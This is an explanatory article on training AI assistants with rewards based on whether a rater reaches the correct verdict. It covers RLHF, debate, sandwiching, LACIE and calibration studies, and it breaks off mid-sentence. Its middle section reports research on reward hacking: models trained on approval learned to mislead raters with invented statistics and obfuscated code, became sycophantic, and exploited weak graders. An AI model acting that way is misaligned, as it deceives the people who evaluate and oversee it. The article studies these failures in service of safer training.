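# Rewarding AI assistance by whether the assisted rater reaches the correct verdict

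## What does it mean to reward an assistant for the rater's correct verdict?

A verdict-accuracy reward is a training signal for AI models that help others judge. The model, called the assistant, writes a message, which may be an answer with its reasoning, a critique of another text, or a list of evidence. A rater, either a person or a weaker model, reads the message and gives a verdict, for example that a program works or that a summary is accurate. The trainers already know the correct verdict, called the ground-truth label, and reward the assistant when the rater's verdict matches it. The reward does not depend on how much the rater liked the message.

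The scheme is a variation on reinforcement learning, which developers already use to train language models. A model produces several outputs for a task, some procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many thousands of tasks, the model gradually shifts towards whatever earns a high reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

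A few lines of code can score an answer to an arithmetic problem. Nobody has such code for judging whether a summary is fair or medical advice is sound, so developers turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. A common form, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each output a score r and predicts that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when A's score is much higher. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs with a high r, which costs far less than asking a person to judge each one. Some developers replace the raters with another language model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback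 (RLAIF).

Both versions inherit the rater's mistakes. A wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one, so a model in training can learn to produce such answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes RLHF as fundamentally limited by how well humans can evaluate a model's output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. A verdict-accuracy reward keeps the rater but rewards the assistant for helping the rater reach the correct verdict.

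### Four rewards in one notation

Let x be the task, including everything the rater sees without help, such as a question and an answer that may be wrong. Let y be the label, m the assistant's message and f the rater, so the rater's verdict is v = f(x, m). The label and the verdict are each either "accept" (the answer is right) or "reject" (the answer is wrong). Let a be the model's own verdict, and v₀ the verdict the rater would give on x without a message.

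| Reward | Payment | Uses a rater | Uses a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 if v = accept, otherwise 0 | yes | no |
| Verdict accuracy | 1 if v = y, otherwise 0 | yes | yes |
| Own answer | 1 if a = y, otherwise 0 | no | yes |
| Gain | verdict accuracy with m, minus verdict accuracy without it | yes, with and without help | yes |

A Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems used two of these rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote solutions and a weaker model judged them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model earned an approval reward equal to the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. In a comparison run with no judge, the same model earned an own-answer reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it did not. Researchers call this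 reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

Even a model trained to judge can be rewarded for its own verdict rather than a rater's. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge model to pick the better of two candidate programs. The reward depends only on whether running the programs against test cases shows that the choice was correct, so no reader has to use the judge's reasoning.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formal statement of verdict accuracy. People read a short text and decide whether a human or an AI wrote it, using a model-written list of features to look for that gives no verdict. Because readers differ, the paper represents their decisions as a probability distribution, and the value of an explanation is the expected utility of the decision a reader makes after seeing it. If a correct decision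 has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, this value is the share of readers who would decide correctly. Asking thousands of people at every training step is impractical, so Shu and colleagues fitted a predictor to recorded human decisions and used the logarithm of its output as the reward. The logarithm doesn't change how explanations for a given text rank, but it heavily penalizes an explanation that misleads nearly everyone.

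The rewards also combine. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two images people prefer. A second, frozen model, the listener, read the first model's reasoning with the final answer removed and gave a probability p to the correct image. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was

0.5 × (1 if the model's own choice is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5).

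A correct choice is worth 0.5. A completely convinced listener adds at most 0.25, and a listener at or below even odds adds nothing.

When x contains the item being judged, the assistant's message m cannot change whether that item is correct. If the assistant writes the answer itself, y depends on m, and a scheme that rewards only verdict accuracy would give full reward for an obviously wrong answer that the rater rejects. Such a scheme needs a separate reward for correct answers.

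### A hundred answers

Suppose a rater checks 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. After reading messages from assistant P, the rater accepts all 100. After reading messages from assistant H, the rater accepts 55 of the right answers and rejects 32 of the wrong ones.

| | Assistant P | Assistant H |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 55 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 8 |
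| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 32 |
| Approval | 100% | 63% |
| Verdict accuracy | 60% | 87% |

Training on approval favours P, while training on verdict accuracy favours H. The rater's 60% accuracy with P equals the share of right answers in the set, so a rater who accepted every answer without reading it would do equally well. All 40 errors under P are false acceptances, wrong answers that the rater takes to be right.

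The own-answer reward could rank either assistant higher. Suppose P, asked for its own verdicts, classifies 95 of the answers correctly and H only 90. P then gets the higher reward, although a rater who relies on P's messages accepts every wrong answer. This happens because the own-answer reward depends on what the assistant knows, whether or not it conveys any of that to the rater.

Verdict accuracy as defined here treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is often a poor choice. If a false acceptance has a weight of 3 and the rejection of a right answer has a weight of 1, P's weighted errors total 120 and H's total 29. If rejecting a right answer has a weight of 10 and a false acceptance has a weight of 1, P does better, with a total of 40 against H's 58. The utility function in Shu and colleagues' general formula can include such weights, though their experiments use the unweighted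 version.

### Paying only for the improvement

H's 87% is an improvement only if the rater does worse alone. If the unaided rater gets 70 of the 100 right, H raises accuracy by 17 points and P lowers it by 10. If the unaided rater gets 90 right, H also lowers accuracy, by 3 points. For a single item, the gain is +1 when the message turns a wrong verdict into a correct one, −1 when it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and 0 when it does neither.

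Subtracting v₀ doesn't change which message scores highest for a given task and rater, because v₀ is the same whatever the assistant writes. It also has no effect on training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Shu and colleagues used in their experiments. GRPO compares each message with the average of other messages for the same task, so the fixed baseline cancels out. The gain, verdict accuracy minus v₀, is more useful for comparing tasks, because it separates those where the assistant can help from those where the rater would have reached the correct verdict anyway.

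*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the gain as a training reward. In its medical example, a vision model has already estimated a patient's risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, and a language model searches the radiology report for findings that the estimate misses. The reward is the payoff from the best decision given both the findings and the estimate, minus the payoff from the best decision given the estimate alone, scaled to the size of the improvement possible in that case. The language model also receives full reward for reporting nothing when there is nothing to add, and no reward for findings that are not in the report.

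"Best decision available" means the choice of an ideal decision-maker who draws the right conclusion from every finding. The formula doesn't include an actual doctor's decisions, so the reward measures how much useful information the message contains, even though a hurried reader might get little of it. The gain in the table above instead uses the actual rater's verdicts.

### When the rater gives a probability

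A yes-or-no verdict discards how sure the rater was. Some schemes therefore ask for a probability q that the answer is right and score q against the outcome. Set y = 1 if the answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The quadratic score is

S(q, y) = 1 − (y − q)².

A rater who says 0.8 scores 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define such a rule as one under which predicting the true distribution is an optimal report, so that no other report has a higher expected score. For the quadratic score a short calculation confirms it. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score of reporting q is

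1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.79, and a report of complete certainty has 0.70. Many natural-looking rules do not give the honest report the highest expected score. If the score were the probability placed on the true outcome, the honest report of 0.7 would average 0.58 and a report of 1 would average 0.70, so the rule would reward people for exaggerating.

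The same property holds for an assistant whose reward is S(q, y), where q is now the rater's probability after reading the message. If the evidence supports 0.7, the assistant does best on average by leaving the rater at 0.7, and overselling the answer lowers its average reward. A yes-or-no reward does not discourage overselling in this way. Hullman and colleagues point out that scoring a binary decision amounts to a threshold rule on the underlying belief, so every probability on the same side of the threshold gets the same score. When the answer is right, a message that moves the rater from 0.55 to 0.95 earns nothing extra for verdict accuracy but raises the quadratic score from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

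Shu and colleagues' reward resembles another well-known proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, in that both take the logarithm of a probability. But the probability in their reward is the predicted chance that a reader decides correctly, and none of their readers say how confident they are.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers used the rater's accuracy to measure AI assistance before they used it as a reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is an early clear case. It proposed that two AI agents argue over a question in short alternating statements while a human judge decides who wins. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning, so it is rewarded when the judge prefers it to its rival. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honest play wins and the judge reaches correct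 verdicts, even though neither agent is rewarded for them directly.

Their one completed experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two agents who could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had committed to in advance. With these pixels, the judge chose the true digit in 88.9% of cases. With four pixels, the figure rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The experiment reported the judge's accuracy but did not directly reward either agent for it. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it together with the agents would have assumed knowledge of the truth during the game, and they wanted debate to work without that knowledge.

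Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that a model trained on careless evaluation would learn to give answers that look good but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases. They hoped an equally capable critic could point out the flaws. They trained the critic to imitate human-written critiques, without a reward. They could hardly have rewarded it for verdict accuracy, because their main task, summarising stories and articles, lacked ground truth, which they list as their first limitation. Without ground truth, a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a fair critique of a bad one. Measuring how much critiques improve evaluators' speed and accuracy would settle whether they help, and this measure appears in a forum post about the work, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*.

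An experimental design for measuring this already existed. Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the idea and tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help or expert-written material. At the end, experts check how well the non-experts did. If a test set already has reliable answers, those can be used instead of the experts.

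In the trial, participants answered exam questions and questions about long stories under a five-minute limit, and could chat with an unreliable AI model as they worked. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions and five participants for each task, and one participant was left out of each analysis for doing too well unaided. The one left out of the exam analysis scored 84% alone, against 57% for the others, and sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model.

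In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes how her team at Google DeepMind tested a fact-checking assistant that searches for evidence and writes a report. They compared raters' accuracy with and without it. She warns that an overall improvement can hide over-reliance, because raters may do better with the assistant when it is right but worse than they would alone when it is wrong.

Training with a verdict-accuracy reward uses the final score of such a test as the reward. This breaks the central rule of sandwiching on the training tasks, because the labels bring expert knowledge into the training. Kenton and colleagues also object in passing that anyone who had the labels would use them directly instead of using a judge. A developer still has reason to use a judge because labels exist for only some tasks, and the developer wants an assistant whose messages help raters on the rest.

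## What goes wrong when the reward is the rater's approval?

When labels are missing, developers usually reward approval instead, even though this also rewards convincing errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of what can result. The researchers trained two small language models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge answers written before and after the training. Every question had a known correct answer that the raters did not see, so the researchers could measure how often the models answered correctly and how often the raters judged those answers correctly.

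### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading task used questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people can't read 5,000 tokens in that time. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34.

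Wen and colleagues trained their models with three substitutes for human verdicts. For reading, one reward model imitated earlier human judgements of answers with arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

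| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The false-acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it failed. With the first reward, raters' verdict accuracy (100% minus the error rate) fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, worse than a coin toss, while their approval went up.

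Carelessness doesn't explain the drop. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and where the increase in errors only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

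Before training, the reading model often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant quotations, or began by arguing for one option and finished by arguing for the other. After training, it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its choice, and kept its argument consistent. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. They also had fewer of the obvious bugs that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its flaw was easy to find.

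### A grader without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance to be right. The software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

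Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the other reading reward.

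Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the grader's information on purpose, because real raters cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes many rating jobs, but it means the reading results show only what happens when neither the model nor the grader can find out the answer, which is not the usual situation in RLHF. This criticism applies less to the programming results, because the cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward came from running the program. Even there, a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow.

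Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that it has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. In one public case, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model responding approvingly to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

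### A weak grader and a strong one

Later experiments with newer models mostly use another model in place of the human rater, so researchers can follow the errors throughout training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A grader marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

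The researchers ran the same training with two graders. They compared both with a reference panel of three leading models from different companies, whose scores they did not use in training. Before training began, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of each.

With the weak grader, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. To examine the gains in training score, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the last check, 25 training steps earlier, and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with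 no upward trend. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise when trained against the weak grader in medicine.

Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, matched the panel's. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, when they could infer a claim that the answer never made, or when the answer merely touched on the right topic. The weak grader made these mistakes about seven times as often as the strong one.

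The rubrics were still flawed with a better grader. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors. These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel consists of models that may share some of the graders' weaknesses.

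Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a wider gap between approval and correctness using school mathematics problems with exact answers. A Qwen3 model judged its own solutions and trained on the ones it accepted. The share of solutions accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of incorrect solutions accepted rose from 65% to 91%. These figures imply that the judge's verdict accuracy fell from roughly 48% to 27%.

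The new errors also misled judges that had not been used in training. Gemma's false acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and that of a larger Qwen3 model rose from 57% to 77%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it got most problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 9–13 points. The effect appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

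### Why the rater's accuracy drops

A rater's accuracy is an average over the answers the rater happens to see, and training changes those answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer m with a probability proportional to

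π₀(m) × e^(β·r(m)),

where π₀(m) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, r(m) is its reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. A type of answer becomes more common if its average value of e^(β·r) is higher than that of the other answers. As β grows, this average depends more and more on the few answers with the highest rewards.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% contain an error the rater usually notices, and 2% contain an error the rater never notices. The rater accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of those with noticeable errors, and all of those with unnoticed errors. The reward is the probability that the rater accepts the answer.

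| β | Right answers | Approval | Rater's verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 10 | 92% | 91% | 83% |
| 20 | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| 50 | 17% | 98% | 15% |

Light training helps because it mostly removes noticeable errors. Heavier training fills the output with the 2% of answers that the rater always accepts. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who watches only approval sees no reason to stop training.

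A second rater might err at random on 20% of answers of every kind. This rater starts out less accurate than the first, at 80% against 90%, but right answers still earn the highest reward, so heavy training makes nearly all the answers right. The rater's accuracy stays at 80%. The first rater ends up far less accurate because their errors favoured one kind of wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested this account on sycophancy. For questions in which the user states a false belief, they had reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. They then generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest.

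An error in the grader does damage only if the model can produce answers that exploit it and those answers score higher than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training with an exact checker raised a model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With one weakened checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another weakened checker gave full marks to any output containing the right decision word. Every output contained it, so they all received the same reward and training could not favour one over another.

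All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that began copying keywords a judge happened to favour. Nothing had directed it to those keywords, but copying them was an easier way to score than doing the task well.

Tests before training still have some value. Mahmoud and colleagues' more accurate grader held up better, and Zhou could rank settings by risk using the judge's initial false-acceptance rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers. But accuracy doesn't guarantee that a grader will hold up. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that models still exploit the more accurate mathematics graders, especially fine-tuned ones.

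### Rewarding correct answers instead

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the model's. False acceptance fell to about 1%, compared with 72% when the judge was told to recompute the answer but did not have to commit to one first. This works when the judge can solve the problem unaided, as Zhou's could 93% of the time, but raters who need an assistant often can't. On programming problems, the same rule made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

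Two of the studies included a run that replaced approval with an own-answer reward. In Zhou's run, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen. In Wen and colleagues' run, correctness improved and false acceptance rose far less than under the approval rewards. These comparisons are evidence that the approval reward was at fault, but they do not test a reward for the rater's correct verdict. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues used one.

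The own-answer reward also left a problem for assistance because, in the reading task, it depended on whether the model chose the right option, regardless of its argument. Wen and colleagues found the resulting arguments generally unconvincing, and raters often answered that they were unsure.

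## What happens when a model is trained on whether its readers decide correctly?

Two methods from 2024 address this weakness of the own-answer reward by adding a reader to the training. The first trains a model to word its answers so that people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The second trains a model to write paragraphs that let people work out how likely each possible answer to a question is. Both use a language model as the reader during training and were tested on people afterwards.

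### Ranking answers by a listener's response

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, worked with trivia questions. The assistant answers a question, and the rater, which they call the listener, accepts or rejects the answer. The listener can't look anything up and has to judge by the wording, such as a stated percentage, a hedge, a confident tone or a supporting detail. The researchers built their training data as follows:

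1. A Mistral-7B model answered each of 10,000 questions ten times. Its instructions asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident it was and why.
2. A follow-up prompt extracted the short answer from each response, and a comparison with the dataset's accepted answers gave the ground-truth label.
3. A program replaced the short answer in the text with a placeholder. Without this step, the listener fell back on its own knowledge, and it accepted most answers when the same model played both parts.
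4. The listener, also Mistral-7B, read what was left. Its prompt told it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept any answer that sounded confident. An answer counted as accepted if the listener's probability of saying yes was above 0.66, the median in the training data.
5. The researchers paired different answers to the same question and marked one of each pair as better.

The ranking puts right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects equally at the top, followed by right answers that it rejects, then wrong answers that it accepts. Unlike plain verdict accuracy, this ranking treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one.

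Some questions yield useful pairs even if all ten answers are wrong. If the listener accepted six and rejected four, each rejected answer ranks above each accepted one, and the model can learn to sound less sure about similar questions. Ranking by correctness alone would produce no pairs for such a question. The final set contained 13,785 pairs, split equally among the five possible kinds of comparison.

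Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the trained model gives answer m with a probability π(m) proportional to π₀(m) × e^(β·r(m)). Solving this for the reward gives

r(m) = (1/β) × log(π(m) / π₀(m)) + a constant,

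where the constant is the same for every answer to a given question. Apart from that constant, an answer's reward is a measure of how much more likely the training has made it. DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the model so that the better answer in each pair becomes the more probable winner. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one raises the predicted chance that the better one wins from 50% to 80%.

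### Results with the listener and with people

The researchers compared LACIE with the untrained model and with a model trained by DPO to prefer right answers to wrong ones, regardless of what the listener thought of them. They tested all three on 1,000 new questions with the same listener. In the table, separation (AUROC) is the chance that the listener gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the wording doesn't help the listener tell right answers from wrong ones. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and an abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I'm not sure".

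| Model | Training | Separation | Precision | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.54 | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | correctness only | 0.58 | 63% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | LACIE | 0.74 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 0.57 | 55% | 13% |
| Llama3-8B | correctness only | 0.63 | 63% | 10% |
| Llama3-8B | LACIE | 0.72 | 70% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | none | 0.53 | 58% | 13% |
| Llama3-70B | correctness only | 0.65 | 78% | 12% |
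| Llama3-70B | LACIE | 0.80 | 84% | 33% |

Training on correctness alone made the wording somewhat more informative, and LACIE added another 13 points of separation on average. But for the chat version of Llama3-8B, the two methods had almost the same separation (0.72 and 0.71) and the same precision, although the listener accepted more of the right answers after LACIE.

The abstentions follow from the ranking. The assistant writes the answer itself, and a wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right answer that the listener accepts. None of the training examples contained an abstention, but saying "I don't know" is an easy way to be rejected. Mistral's accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same (59% before training, 60% after). It mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The original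 model was right on 33% of the questions that the trained model declined and on 62% of the others. A user who would rather have a guess still loses the correct answers to that 33%.

For the human test, the researchers took 100 questions, half of which the original Mistral model had answered correctly, and collected an answer to each from both the original and the trained model. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk accepted or rejected the answers as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. A correct verdict earned 1 point, accepting a wrong answer lost 1 point, and rejecting a correct one lost half a point, though the workers' pay didn't depend on the score. The researchers excluded any item whose answer the worker already knew, leaving 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

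| | Original model | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Verdict accuracy | 52% | 69% |

False acceptances fell by 47%, while acceptance of right answers barely changed. The answers were no more accurate, with 37 right in both sets, so the workers judged better because the wording had changed. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail, sometimes in an authoritative tone, when it was right. Some of the extra rejections were probably easy, since the trained model sometimes answered with a form of "I don't know."

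The study is small, and the workers never saw answers from the model trained on correctness alone. The human results therefore show that LACIE is better than no training, but they can't show how much the listener contributed. The evidence for that comes from the simulated tests. The workers also had only the wording to judge by, which is a fair way to test whether confidence tracks correctness but differs from checking a program or a summary with a critique in hand.

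### Why a probability teaches more than a yes or no

LACIE's cutoff turns the listener's probability into a yes or no, so an answer that produces a probability of 0.67 counts the same as one that produces 0.99.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers with good evidence and 100 with weak evidence. 90% of the first group are right, and 60% of the second. Honest wording would make the reader 90% confident in the well-supported answers and 60% confident in the others. Uniform wording would make the reader 75% confident in every answer, and overconfident wording would make that 99%.

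| Wording | Verdict accuracy | Average log score | Cautious reader's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | −0.50 | +50 |
| Uniform | 75% | −0.56 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 75% | −1.16 | −50 |

To measure verdict accuracy, the reader accepts any answer they think has a probability above 0.5 of being correct. The reader accepts all 200 answers under every wording, and 150 of them are correct, so a binary reward gives the assistant no reason to choose honest wording. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave to what turned out to be true, is highest for honest wording.

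The last column shows how the difference affects a reader who gains 1 point by acting on a right answer, loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 for doing nothing. This reader benefits from acting only when the probability that an answer is right is above 0.8. With honest wording, the reader acts only on the well-supported answers, gaining 90 points and losing 40. With uniform wording, the reader never acts, because every answer is given a probability of 0.75. That wording is still perfectly calibrated, since three quarters of the answers are right. With overconfident wording, the reader acts on every answer, gaining 150 points and losing 200.

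A binary reward can even favor overconfidence. If the reader in training accepts an answer only when more than 0.8 confident in it, honest wording leads to 130 correct verdicts out of 200, because the reader rejects 60 right answers in the weaker group. Overconfident wording pushes the reader past the cutoff and leads to 150 correct verdicts, so the assistant would receive more reward for it.

The same weakness affects models trained on their own answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalize guessing, and reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with such a reward makes a model's stated confidence less reliable. Its remedy is to have the model state a confidence and to add a Brier score, a form of the quadratic score, for that confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward. If c is the stated confidence and k is 1 for a right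 answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

k − (c − k)².

Because the Brier score is proper, an honest c maximizes the model's expected reward. If the model's answer is right with probability p, that expected reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the leading k, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, much as LACIE's ranking gives full credit to a wrong answer that the listener rejects.

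*LoVeC* (2025) extends this approach to long texts by rewarding the model for giving each statement a confidence score that matches the statement's factual accuracy. These three methods reward the number the model states and involve no reader, so how a person would understand the text does not affect the reward.

### Paragraphs that lead to good forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the reader's probabilities directly. Someone asks a model for a paragraph on a topic and later faces a related question. In the paper's example, a doctor reads a model-written case report and then has to diagnose the patient. The reader uses the paragraph z and the question x to make a forecast f(x, z), which assigns a probability to each possible answer.

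They define a model as linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts the reader makes from its texts are calibrated. In the strictest version, among all cases where the reader forecasts, say, 60% for disease A and 40% for disease B, A must be the true answer in 60% and B in 40%. A weaker version covers only the reader's top answers, so those given a 70% probability must be right 70% of the time.

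Band and colleagues use earlier theory to derive a guarantee about decisions from calibration in this sense. If a reader's forecasts are strictly calibrated, always taking the action that looks best under the forecast does at least as well, on average, as any other rule for turning forecasts into actions. The reader can also calculate the expected losses in advance. With the weaker version, the same guarantee holds for a narrower choice, between answering the question and saying "I don't know" at a fixed loss. Neither version ensures that the forecasts are informative, as the uniform wording above illustrates.

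The reward is the log score, log f(x, z)_y, where y is the true answer. It avoids the loophole in LACIE's ranking because the question is fixed and its true answer doesn't depend on what the model writes. A wrong answer that the reader dismisses doesn't raise the reward unless the paragraph also moves the reader towards the right one, and a bare "I don't know" gives the reader no candidate answers.

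One of the trained model's paragraphs was about which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel. It gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. The answer is *Treasure Island*, so if a reader adopted these probabilities, the model's reward would be log 0.75, or −0.29. If the answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. If the paragraph had named one wrong book with complete certainty, the reward would have been −9.2, the lowest the researchers allowed.

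Their training of Llama 2 7B had three stages:

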